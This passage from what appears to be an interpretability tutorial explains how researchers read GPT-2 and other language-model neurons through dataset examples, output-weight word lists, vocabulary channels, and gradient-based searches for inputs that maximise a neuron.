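Neuronpedia lets people browse GPT-2 small's neurons by layer and number, and enter their own text. It started with data and tools from the other two projects. Readings of the same neuron can differ. For neuron 128 in layer 6, one description on Neuronpedia is "the letter N", and another, by GPT-4 Turbo, is abbreviations and initials. Users have put the same neuron on a list about sports and on one for "polysemantic or mysterious neurons". According to Neuronpedia, GPT-4 Turbo gave no description of neuron 1950 in layer 0 and wrote that the examples contained too little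 information.

The procedure also works on newer models. For Llama-3-8B, *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* provides a viewer and more than 14 million text snippets, roughly 30 per neuron.

### From output weights to words

Top passages don't show what a neuron does once it is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. If its output weights promote capitalised words, the capital-letter explanation becomes more likely.

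We find those words by taking the dot product of the neuron's output weights with each token's unembedding vector, its entry in the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. In GPT-2 small this takes 50,257 dot products and requires no text. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest dot products and suppresses those with the lowest.

Take the four-dimensional neuron from earlier, with output weights of (0, 0.5, −1, 0), and a vocabulary of just four tokens:

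| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Logit without the neuron | Logit with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " an" | (0, 1, −1, 0) | 1.5 | −2 | −0.72 |
| " the" | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.75 | −2 | −1.71 |
| " pear" | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2.70 |
| " a" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | −0.75 | 2 | 1.71 |

GPT-2 normalises the stream once more before computing the logits, which includes subtracting the mean of the stream's entries. We therefore first subtract the mean of the output weights, −0.125, to get (0.125, 0.625, −0.875, 0.125). The score for " an" is then 0.625 + 0.875 = 1.5. The neuron promotes " an" most and suppresses " a".

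The logits in the table are for the text on which the neuron's activation was 1.95. Without the neuron, the stream is (4, 0, 4, 0), which normalises to (1, −1, 1, −1). With it, the stream is (4, 0.98, 2.05, 0), which normalises to about (1.51, −0.52, 0.20, −1.18). The logit of " an" rises by 1.28 and that of " a" falls by 0.29, as expected from the scores.

But " pear" also rises, by 0.70, although its score is 0. Normalising also divides by the standard deviation, which the neuron lowers from 2 to 1.48, and this makes every logit larger in magnitude. In the real model, thousands of neurons and heads contribute to a stream with 768 entries, so one neuron usually has much less influence on the standard deviation. The order of the tokens is then nearly the same for every text, and only the size of the effect varies. A few GPT-2 neurons do work mainly through the standard deviation, and their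 word lists are not very informative.

The final normalisation also has a learned scale and shift. We can multiply the scale into the unembedding matrix, and the shift gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty regardless of the text. McCormick describes large bonuses for frequent words such as "the" and large penalties for rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Both kinds of token often appear as the closest matches to a vector, whatever the vector represents. McCormick replaces such matches in the tables with the label "high bias", although this probably hides a few real matches.

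Word lists also show only a neuron's direct effect on the logits. Every later layer takes the neuron's output as part of its input and may transform it. The list is therefore most trustworthy for neurons in the last layer, and can be close to meaningless for a neuron that mainly prepares information for later layers.

### What the shared embeddings add

GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the stream back into logits. Each token's unembedding vector is therefore also the vector it starts out with, before the position embedding is added. So we can compare a neuron's input weights with the vocabulary too, and get a list of tokens the neuron may respond to.

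McCormick made both comparisons for every neuron in GPT-2 small. Neuron 2361 in layer 10 has input weights that resemble "baseball" and output weights that resemble "player", so it seems to help predict "player" after "baseball". A neuron in the first layer links "pop" with "balloon" in the same way. Such clear pairs were unusual. Many neurons, especially in the first layer, had input weights that resembled a group of related words, but far fewer had output weights with a recognisable meaning.

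Comparing a neuron's input weights with token embeddings becomes less reliable in later layers, because the residual stream at each token accumulates information from other tokens and earlier layers. Some researchers also suspect that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small acts as an extension of the embedding, perhaps because the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute output logits. If so, later neurons respond to a token's embedding combined with that layer's output, and comparing their weights with the embedding alone misses part of what they respond to.

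Models such as Llama 3 and Mistral have separate input and output matrices. McCormick doubts that the technique can work on them, though other researchers have had some success applying the output matrix to Llama's middle and late layers.

### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, provided a framework for combining the two readings. They described an MLP layer as a memory in which each neuron's input weights are a key and its output weights are a value. Without the biases, the GPT-2 version is:

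layer output = GELU(key 1 · normalised stream) × value 1 + GELU(key 2 · normalised stream) × value 2 + …

A dictionary returns one entry for each word we look up. An MLP layer returns a sum of all its values, with more weight on those whose keys match the stream well. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention heads.)

The study used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, not GPT-2. People looked for patterns in the texts that best matched each key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while patterns of meaning were more common in the upper layers. In the upper layers, the values also tended to promote tokens that were likely to follow those texts. A value's top token matched the actual next token far more often than chance, but for only a few per cent of neurons. So the theory that a neuron recognises a pattern and promotes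 its continuation fits some neurons well but does not explain most of them.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, a 2022 follow-up by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, included GPT-2 small among the models it studied. It treats the residual stream at every depth as a provisional prediction that each neuron adjusts slightly. Many neurons promoted a small set of tokens with related meanings, which is a looser requirement than predicting the exact next token.

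### The neuron that promotes " an"

Miller and Neo found an especially clear case in 2023 while trying to explain how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model hasn't produced yet. They struggled to find a prompt on which GPT-2 small ranked " an" first, so they switched to GPT-2 Large. In the prompt that worked, someone climbs a pear tree and picks a pear, then climbs an apple tree and picks something. GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64 per cent.

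To find where this came from, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer. The logit of " an" minus that of " a" jumped after MLP layer 31, counting from 0.

Next, they used activation patching, which inserts activations from one prompt into another. They changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, so that GPT-2 Large predicted " a", and then restored the activations from the apple prompt one layer at a time. MLP layers 0 and 31 stood out. When they restored single neurons in layer 31, neuron 892 alone recovered 50 per cent of the difference between the two logits. Restoring the whole layer recovered 49 per cent, so the layer's other 5,119 neurons added nothing on balance.

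This patching test is the reverse of an ablation, which would switch neuron 892 off on the apple prompt and measure how far the preference for " an" drops. Patching shows that the neuron can restore much of the preference in this prompt, but GPT-2 Large may not need it, because other neurons might make up for its absence.

The dataset examples fit this account. On Neuroscope, the neuron activates most strongly on tokens that come just before " an". The coloured tokens are therefore words like "picked", and a person who looked only at them would see no pattern. Nanda raised a related point on Miller and Neo's project page. He objected that "encoding for an" sounds as if the neuron is active on "an" itself, when the more interesting fact is that it predicts the word.

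Twenty passages show little about the neuron's ordinary behaviour, so Miller and Neo also ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction. At the highest activations it always was, though the relationship was somewhat noisy at lower ones. The model predicted " an" only about 1,500 times, although the word occurred about 12,000 times, which helps explain why a good prompt was hard to find.

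The neuron's output weights support the same conclusion. Their dot product is higher with " an" than with any other token, and no other neuron in the model has a higher dot product with " an". The neuron also promotes variants such as " An" and "an". Several other neurons promote " an", but less strongly.

Searching for more such neurons through output weights alone gave mixed results. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 strongly promotes " though", but its activation was a poor guide to whether the model would predict that word. The neuron also promotes " however" and similar words. Miller and Neo then looked for exclusive pairs, in which the neuron promotes one token far more than any other and no other neuron promotes that token nearly as much. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation and the prediction of its token were strongly correlated. These are the most extreme pairs in the model, so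 we can't infer from them how well the method would work on a typical neuron.

### Splitting a neuron into several word lists

The words that the " though" neuron promotes are related, but many neurons promote a jumble, as we would expect if they are polysemantic. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to split a neuron's weights into several directions, which they call vocabulary channels, each with a clearer word list.

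Their method relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. We subtract the mean from each number, divide by the standard deviation, raise the result to the fourth power, take the average and subtract 3, so that a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is about 995. If half the tokens have a score of 1, it is −2. In two language models, neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts mostly had much higher kurtosis than random neurons from the same layers.

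The method, called ROTATE, starts with one weight vector of a neuron and searches for a reflected version of it that minimises:

loss = 1 − cosine similarity to the original weights − λ × log(1 + kurtosis)

The cosine term keeps the channel close to the neuron's own weights, and the kurtosis term favours channels that strongly affect only a few tokens. After up to 3,000 steps of gradient descent, the program hides the tokens that stood out and starts again from the same weights. It does this 50 times. When it didn't hide those tokens, it kept finding much the same channel. It also has to hide "glitch tokens" from the start, because these barely trained tokens have extreme vectors that pull the search towards them.

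The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and from texts that activated it. Another prompt then produced 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that did not, and the channel passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the fitting ones. In a separate test, a language model saw a text that excited the neuron and had to pick the right channel's description out of five. For comparison, the researchers also split the neurons into SAE latents in two ways, and the table gives the better result of the two:

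| Model and layer | Channels that passed | SAE latents that passed | Texts matched to the right channel | Texts matched to the right SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

Random channels passed 17 to 25 per cent of the time, and chance in the matching test is 20 per cent. The channels therefore contain information about the neurons, but in Gemma more than half of them failed the first test.

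These checks on behaviour are essential because the word lists alone can't show that a channel is meaningful. A search that rewards short, striking lists might find some even in meaningless weights. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of about 122,000 among 256,000 tokens on the neuron's raw list, roughly where randomly chosen tokens would be. The raw list was a worse guide, though. When Avrahamy and colleagues cut it into groups of 50 tokens and treated each group as a channel, only 10 per cent passed and 4 per cent of texts matched.

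They also ablated individual channels. Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and barely changed it on others. This result partly follows from the method, because they had assigned each text to the channel with which it had the highest dot product. The output test is more independent. They inserted a neuron's output weights into the model in place of a token's vector and had the model describe them. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's top tokens in the descriptions by 87 to 90 per cent, while removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24 per cent.

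A single list would miss part of what one Gemma neuron does. Its activation is positive on code and formal text about negation or plus and minus signs, where it promotes words like "negative". On phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", its activation is strongly negative, which reverses its effect and promotes "until" and "wait". A GPT-2 neuron can't have a strongly negative activation, because GELU never goes below about −0.17.

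For 150 Llama neurons, the researchers combined the channels into two descriptions per neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative. A language model then judged whether these or the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, which come from top texts, better explained a given activation. On texts ranked 100 to 500, it preferred the channel descriptions in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons. The channel descriptions also did better in most tests than descriptions based on both top texts and raw word lists, but the two were nearly tied on the very top texts. Splitting a neuron into channels therefore helps mainly to explain its moderate activations. Neuronpedia uses a simpler combination, giving the describing model the 24 tokens around the highest activation and the ten most promoted tokens.

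Avrahamy and colleagues did not test ROTATE on GPT-2, although they note that it also works for MLP layers without gating. The method can only find features that correspond to words, so it misses neurons that track position or adjust the model's confidence.

### Why image neurons have no word list

Image research has an obvious counterpart to dataset examples, the photographs that excite a neuron, but none to the lists of words a neuron promotes. Even an optimised image shows only what a neuron responds to, not how it affects the network's answer.

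In GPT-2, every neuron adds its output weights directly to the stream from which the model computes its logits, so one matrix multiplication is enough to estimate the neuron's direct effect on the logits. InceptionV1 has no such stream. A middle-layer neuron's output passes through the weights and thresholds of several more layers before it affects the scores for "terrier" or "candle", and its effect depends on what else is in the photograph. Only the units just before the final classifier have weights that connect directly to those scores.

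Even for those units, the result would be a list of categories, not a picture. GPT-2's inputs and outputs are both tokens, so we can compare what excites a neuron with what it promotes and find "baseball" on one side and "player" on the other. An image classifier takes in pixels and produces category scores, so its output weights can't be compared with its inputs in this way. The closest equivalent to reading a neuron's input weights is in the first layer, where each weight multiplies one colour of one pixel and the weights form a small picture, often of an edge.

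## Gradient ascent on relaxed tokens, embeddings and image patches

Searching a corpus can find only texts that someone has written. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, describe two ways this can mislead. A neuron may seem to require correct grammar only because the corpus contains so little ungrammatical text. A neuron that responds to both food and sport may seem to respond to just one of them, because few passages mention both. Constructing an input by gradient ascent, as researchers do for image models, could avoid both problems, but it is much harder to do for text.

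### Why pixel ascent does not carry over

Gradient ascent needs an input that can change by small amounts, as a pixel can. GPT-2's input is a list of token numbers, which are only labels. Token 3,000 may be unrelated to token 2,999, and there is no token 2,999.5, so we can't take the derivative of a neuron's activation with respect to a token.

One way round this is to change the embeddings directly, since these are the vectors the residual stream starts from. Ascent on embeddings raises the activation, but nothing keeps the result close to a real token. Suppose embeddings had two dimensions, with " cat" at (1, 0), " dog" at (0, 1) and " tea" at (−1, −1), and a neuron's activation were the first coordinate minus the second. Then " cat" would give 1, " tea" 0 and " dog" −1. Starting from " cat", ascent might reach (3, −2), where the activation is 5. The nearest token is still " cat", which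 gives only 1, and no text produces the embedding (3, −2).

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so there is far more empty space between tokens. When Poerner and colleagues optimised embeddings directly, the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

A compromise is to feed the model a weighted mixture of tokens and gradually force the mixture towards a single token. The Gumbel-softmax method does this as follows:

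1. Give every token in the vocabulary an adjustable score at each position. A text of 20 GPT-2 tokens needs about a million scores.
2. Apply a softmax to the scores at each position, which gives probabilities p.
3. Add random noise g to the logarithm of each probability. Each g is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Divide by a temperature τ and apply a second softmax: weights = softmax((log p + g) / τ).
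5. Multiply each token's embedding by its weight, add up the results and run the model on the sum.
6. Compute the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to the scores, and change the scores slightly to raise it.
7. Repeat with new noise while slowly lowering τ, and finally keep the highest-scoring token at each position.

Take a single position and the three tokens from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

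| Token | p | log p | Noise | Sum | Weight at τ = 2 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.49 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| " dog" | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| " tea" | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.4 | −2.01 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

At the high temperature, the model's input is 0.38 × (1, 0) + 0.44 × (0, 1) + 0.18 × (−1, −1), or about (0.20, 0.26), which isn't close to any token's embedding. All three tokens have substantial weight, so the gradient can still shift the mixture towards any of them. At the low temperature, the input is (0.05, 0.95), which is almost exactly the embedding of " dog".

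In this draw the noise put " dog" ahead of " cat", although " cat" had the higher probability. Over many draws each token ranks first in proportion to its probability, so " dog" would rank first 30 per cent of the time. The noise matters because a plain softmax may settle on an even mixture that excites the neuron but doesn't correspond to any word. With noise and a low temperature, the model mostly runs on inputs close to single tokens, so a mixture no longer scores well if its individual tokens don't excite the neuron.

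### Success on a small captioning model

Poerner and colleagues tested the method on Imaginet, a pair of recurrent networks that share one set of word embeddings. One network predicts the next word of an image caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes. Both learned from about 566,000 captions. The researchers constructed five-word sequences in four ways: by optimising embeddings, by optimising unrestricted word weights, with a plain softmax, and with Gumbel-softmax. They compared these sequences with the best ones from a corpus search.

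Gumbel-softmax produced significantly higher activations than the corpus search in both networks, while the other three methods were not competitive. For a neuron labelled "race", the corpus sequence with the highest activation was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45. Gumbel-softmax constructed "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which reached 13.32. This sequence also showed that the neuron responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing, which the corpus search had missed.

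The constructed sequences also differed between the two networks. For the next-word network, some ended in grammatical fragments, such as "under an" for the neuron labelled "umbrella". The visual network's constructed sequences rarely contained words like "a" or "under", although its best corpus sequences did. Poerner and colleagues concluded that such words have little effect on the visual network and that the corpus search was misleading.

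This is less encouraging for GPT-2 than it sounds, because the "race" neuron is in the network's output layer. It holds the score for "race" as the next word, so its counterpart in GPT-2 is a logit, whose meaning we know in advance, and not an MLP neuron. In the hidden layer, the researchers optimised groups of neurons because a single one was too easy to drive to its maximum. They also assumed that a higher activation means a better representation, which is doubtful for such odd texts.

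### Why the same method mostly failed on BERT

*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Each run started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. Since the method could change these sentences freely, Bäuerle and Wexler expected it to produce text that activated the neuron more strongly than the originals.

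In Bäuerle and Wexler's experiments, gradient ascent often failed to raise the activation. Changing a single word sometimes worked, and changing whole sentences worked less often. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. When they also let the method change the special markers at either end of the input, it failed completely.

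They offered two explanations. One is that lowering the temperature can discard the best token too early. In one run, they changed a single word and tested every word in the vocabulary at the same position. The word "hands" excited the neuron most, but its weight in the mixture was already very low at that stage, and none of the tokens with a high weight was among the neuron's top words. "Hands" was later eliminated, and the run ended with a choice between three word pieces ("pile", "gas" and "gles"), none of which excited the neuron much.

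In an invented example of how this can happen, the tokens " cat", " dog" and " tea" lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line. The neuron's activation is 1 at " cat" and " dog", 2 at " tea", and 3 at the point 0.5, where there is no token. Ascent may find the even mixture of " cat" and " dog" and reduce the weight of " tea" to almost nothing. As the temperature falls, the method then has to choose between " cat" and " dog", so it ends with an activation of 1, although " tea" would have given 2.

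Bäuerle and Wexler's other explanation is that tokens with similar embeddings may not excite the same neuron. They found a neuron that responded strongly to "for", but none of the tokens nearest to "for" in embedding space was among the thirty words that excited the neuron most. If a neuron responds only very close to one embedding, the gradient elsewhere does not point towards that embedding. A curve detector is easier to optimise for because a slightly misplaced curve still excites it a little.

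A related experiment worked much better. Bäuerle and Wexler recorded a whole layer's activations on a known sentence, then started from random words and searched for an input that reproduced those activations. They recovered much of the sentence, especially from the early layers. In later layers, some words came back as related ones, such as "interests" for "duties". They took the overall result as a sign that the approach has no major conceptual flaw. But this task is easier than maximising a single neuron, because a layer supplies hundreds of target numbers for every token and at least one real sentence is certain to match them all. With a single neuron, the search has only one number to work with, and the input that maximises it may not resemble any sentence.

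### Leaving the vectors free

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) placed one free vector between BERT's opening and closing markers and optimised it for each of 924 neurons, without forcing it towards real words. They then compared each result with the single word that activated the neuron most, which they found by testing the whole vocabulary.

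| | Optimised vector | Most exciting word |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Average length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |

The optimised vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as the word vectors, so their length can't explain an activation 33 times as high. The nearest word was also a poor description of the neuron, since for 99.7 per cent of neurons another word activated the neuron more. The similarity of 0.124 means little, because if BERT's roughly 30,000 word vectors pointed in random directions, an arbitrary vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.14 with the nearest one.

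Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons do not encode words, and that a description based on words captures only about 3 per cent of what a neuron can do. There are good reasons to doubt the second claim. In normal use, BERT processes only the embeddings of real tokens, so an activation of 42 may never occur. The researchers suggest that the optimised vectors may be adversarial inputs, like the noise that unconstrained ascent produces on images. Testing words in isolation may also understate the neuron's normal range, because a phrase could activate it more strongly than any single word.

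The study also uses "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of each layer's output, not the hidden units that the term refers to in other work on GPT-2. These coordinates have no activation function of their own, so there is less reason to expect each one to correspond to a single feature.

Optimising for groups of these coordinates worked better. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues chose the coordinates that the word excited most, relative to each coordinate's maximum, and optimised a vector to excite them all. With 10 coordinates, the word was never the nearest to the optimised vector. With 250, it was the nearest 67 per cent of the time. The test is partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because the word determined which coordinates were chosen. But it shows that unconstrained ascent can recover a word when the target contains enough information about it.

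### An image as input to GPT-2

Benjamin Badger avoided the discreteness problem by giving GPT-2 an image. The experiment, in *Language Model Representations and Features*, uses the input stage (the "stem") of a vision transformer, an image classifier with much the same architecture as GPT-2. The stem divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. GPT-2 small's residual stream has the same width, so Badger could feed these vectors into GPT-2's layers in place of token embeddings. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches (14 rows of 14), which GPT-2 processes from left to right and top to bottom.

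Pixels can change gradually, so ordinary gradient ascent works again. Badger started from random noise and chose one neuron, again meaning one coordinate of a layer's output. At each step the program changed the pixels to bring the neuron's values, across all patches together, closer to a large constant. It then blurred the image and shifted it randomly, as Badger had done for vision transformers in *Transformer and Mixer Features*.

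The images for 16 neurons in each layer showed patches of colour that spread from the top left, in reading order. Much of each image stayed as noise, though the changes covered more of it in deeper layers.

Blurring and shifting are sensible constraints for photographs, which are mostly smooth and show the same objects in different places. Badger saw no reason to expect either property in language, so he repeated the experiment without these constraints. Both patterns remained, and the concentration in the first patches became stronger. The increase is expected, because blurring and shifting both carry colour across the borders between patches.

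In another version, Badger maximised all the coordinates at a single patch. With GPT-2, the image changed at that patch and at earlier ones, even for early layers, and the changes again spread more widely for deeper layers. Later patches couldn't change, because GPT-2's attention can't use later positions. With a vision transformer, the image changed mainly at the chosen patch.

### Why the first patches change most

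Badger explains the concentration in the first patches by counting. Suppose there are three patches and each has the same influence, 1, on the neuron at every position that can use it. The neuron's value at position 1 depends only on patch 1, at position 2 on patches 1 and 2, and at position 3 on all of them. Adding up the influence of each patch gives:

position 1 alone: (1, 0, 0)

positions 1 and 2: (2, 1, 0)

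all three positions: (3, 2, 1)

The objective includes all positions, so patch 1 has three times the influence of patch 3, even though no single position gives it extra weight. In a full grid, the first patch counts 196 times and the last one once. Ascent changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the last patches may hardly change.

Badger noticed that the changes fell off along a curve and not in a straight line, and took this as evidence that the patches are not equally important. But the curve could also arise because a head's attention weights sum to one at each position. A head that treats all available patches equally gives each a weight of 1 at position 1, 1/2 at position 2 and 1/3 at position 3. The totals are then 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, which also fall off along a curve. For the full grid, the two ways of counting give:

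| Assumption | First patch compared with last | Share of the top row | Share of the bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, all patches equal | 1 to 1 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Influence of 1 wherever a patch is available | 196 to 1 | 13.7% | 0.5% |
| Equal shares of 1 at each position | about 1,150 to 1 | 25.8% | 0.3% |

These figures cover a single attention layer and leave out the residual stream, which carries each patch's own vector forward directly. Even so, they show that an attention layer with no preference for any patch would concentrate the changes at the top of the picture. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes attention in GPT-like models as a running average and finds that the first token is a statistical outlier before training starts.

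The broader spread in deeper layers is harder to explain. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that stacking attention layers shifts influence towards the first position, whatever the text. This happens because later layers take in early tokens both directly and through the tokens in between. With three patches and equal attention, patch 1 has 61 per cent of the total influence after one layer and 79 per cent after two. If this were the main effect, Badger's images should have become more concentrated with depth.

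The proof leaves out the residual stream. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes it and finds that it favours recent positions, which often gives the first and last tokens more influence than those in the middle. The theory's predictions matched the measured influence of tokens in pretrained models much better, although those models encode position differently from GPT-2. Even in this theory, each additional layer shifts influence towards earlier positions, so the architecture alone doesn't seem to explain why Badger's images spread out with depth. Training may have made GPT-2's deeper layers draw on more of the input. The gradients may also be larger for deeper neurons, so that even weakly connected patches change visibly.

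Running the same ascent on a GPT-2 with random weights would help distinguish between these explanations, because *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the mask and the residual stream produce a strong position bias before any training. Badger reports no such control for the neuron images.

The experiment can therefore show where in a patch input a neuron's value comes from, but not what text the neuron detects. GPT-2 learned from text alone, and the stem's vectors don't stand for any tokens, so a patch of green can't be translated into words. GPT-2's attention heads may also distribute their weights differently over patches than over sentences, so even the pattern of influence might not hold for text.

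Image information gets through GPT-2's layers. Badger also reconstructed photographs from the output of single layers. The results were recognisable, but those from the early layers were less accurate than a vision transformer's. The top few rows were the worst and contained a lot of fine noise.

### Embeddings that match the target but decode to nonsense

Badger also worked with text, by optimising the embeddings of a short input. In *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, he converts the final vectors back into tokens by using the pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix to score every token for each vector, then keeping the token with the highest score.

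To test the method, he tried to recover "The sky is blue." from the output of GPT-2 small's first block (one attention layer and one MLP layer). With random weights, the method usually came close after 1,000 steps, and more steps often recovered the sentence exactly. With the trained weights, it produced strings of rare tokens such as "srfAttach" and "PsyNetMessage", even when the output matched the target very closely. If he allowed only tokens from the target sentence, the method worked on the trained block, but allowing even a few more words made it fail again.

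The method worked better on larger models. *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings* reports that the method recovered the sentence exactly after two blocks of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. After 21 blocks of the 30-billion-parameter version, it produced "Finally sky established blue instead", but with the 7-billion-parameter version it produced nonsense after only 12 blocks. GPT-2 small may therefore be an especially poor model for this kind of optimisation.

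*Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* suggests why optimised embeddings can match a target output well but decode to nonsense. It changed the embeddings of a sentence about an animal that says "bark" so that ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, would predict "horse". The prediction changed quickly, but the embedding of " bark" moved only about 0.8 units, while " neigh" was 2.5 units away. After 10,000 steps, " bark" was still the nearest token. Starting from random vectors worked just as well. In Llama-3.2-1B, too, small movements were enough to match the target prediction, and the resulting vectors decoded to unrelated tokens. If almost every region of embedding space contains a solution, the one that ascent finds is weak evidence of what text would normally produce the same output.

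### Maximising single coordinates in Llama

In *Language Model Features*, Badger used embedding ascent for feature visualisation, maximising single coordinates of a block's output in Llama models over five tokens at once. The result for coordinate 2000 was "called" repeated five times, and for 2001 it was "Item" repeated five times. Badger compared this with the simple repeated patterns that excite early neurons in vision transformers.

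Models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters gave the same words for the same coordinates, and so did blocks 1, 4 and 8 of the smallest one. Even an untrained Llama gave the same words, so the match can't reflect anything learned in training, including anything about the word "called". Badger described the match as a surprising alignment between models.

A simpler explanation is available, as the method seems to be treating the coordinate's number as a token number. For coordinates 0, 1 and 2, it returned Llama's markers for an unknown token, the start of a text and the end of a text, which are tokens 0, 1 and 2 in Llama's vocabulary. On GPT-2 small, one version of the method returned an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark, "qu" and a dollar sign for coordinates 0 to 3. Apart from "qu", these are tokens 0, 1 and 3 in GPT-2's vocabulary.

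This would happen if the program used the position of the optimised embedding's largest coordinate as a token ID, without first converting the vector into token scores. The residual stream carries every coordinate of the embedding forward, so in a model of any size, even before training, the easiest way to raise coordinate 2000 of a block's output is to raise coordinate 2000 of the input. This explanation is only a guess, but until someone rules it out, the Llama results are not good evidence about features.

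Badger's check on GPT-2 small also counts against the gradient methods. There are only 50,257 possible one-token inputs, and running the model on all of them takes about two seconds. At block 1, the best tokens for coordinates 0 to 3 were " Pwr", " Claud", " Peb" and "View". Neither embedding ascent nor a version that applied a softmax to the token scores at every step, to keep the input closer to a real token, returned any of these.

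In this complete test, the best token for each of the four coordinates was the same at blocks 2, 4 and 8 of the trained GPT-2 small, but changed from block to block when the weights were random. So some agreement between layers appears to come from training, even though the Llama experiment couldn't show it.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) still use a continuous method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, optimising in embedding space to recover a model's input from its last layer. For feature visualisation, *ContextBench* (2025) describes optimised embeddings and Gumbel-softmax as early approaches that had partial success on smaller language models. Much of the later work uses the gradient only to choose which real tokens to try.

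## Searching for a prompt token by token

The methods that made optimised prompts workable keep the prompt as ordinary tokens throughout the search. They use the gradient to guess which replacement tokens might raise the activation, run the model on some of them, and keep the best. They therefore never have to convert a mixture of tokens into a real token at the end, the step where some of the Gumbel-softmax runs on BERT went wrong.

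### The gradient with respect to a one-hot token

A one-hot vector represents a token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token itself is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding, but a multiplication has a derivative and a lookup does not. We can therefore calculate how the neuron's activation would change if any of the 50,257 entries rose slightly, including the entries for tokens that are not in the prompt. For each token, the derivative is:

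score = token's embedding · gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced this estimate to find single-character changes that make a text classifier misclassify its input. *OutFlip* (2021) represents a token swap as a vector with −1 at the old token's entry and +1 at the new token's, so the estimated change in activation is the new token's score minus the old token's.

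A prompt of 12 GPT-2 tokens has about 603,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing each one takes a forward pass, but a single backward pass can estimate the effects of them all, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains.

The estimate assumes that the activation keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one embedding to the other, which is rarely true. Take the three embeddings from the earlier example, " cat" at (1, 0), " dog" at (0, 1) and " tea" at (−1, −1). Suppose a neuron's activation is the first coordinate minus twice the square of the second, and the prompt currently contains " dog". The gradient there is (1, −4), which gives:

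| Token | Score | Estimated change | Actual activation | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | 1 | +5 | 1 | +3 |
| " dog" | −4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| " tea" | 3 | +7 | −3 | −1 |

The estimate ranks " tea" first, although " tea" would lower the activation and " cat" would raise it. A program that tested both would choose " cat", so the practical methods use the estimated scores only to shortlist tokens, which they then test.

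### The greedy loop

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used such shortlists to write prompts for BERT and its relative RoBERTa. For one task, they added a few tokens to a film review so that the model would fill in a blank with a word showing whether the review was positive. They improved the added tokens one at a time, using the gradient to select the 10 or 100 most promising replacements, running the model on each, and keeping the best.

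RoBERTa classified 91.4 per cent of test reviews correctly with the resulting prompts, compared with 85.2 per cent with a prompt the researchers had written by hand. The search objective did not reward readable text, and the best added text was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

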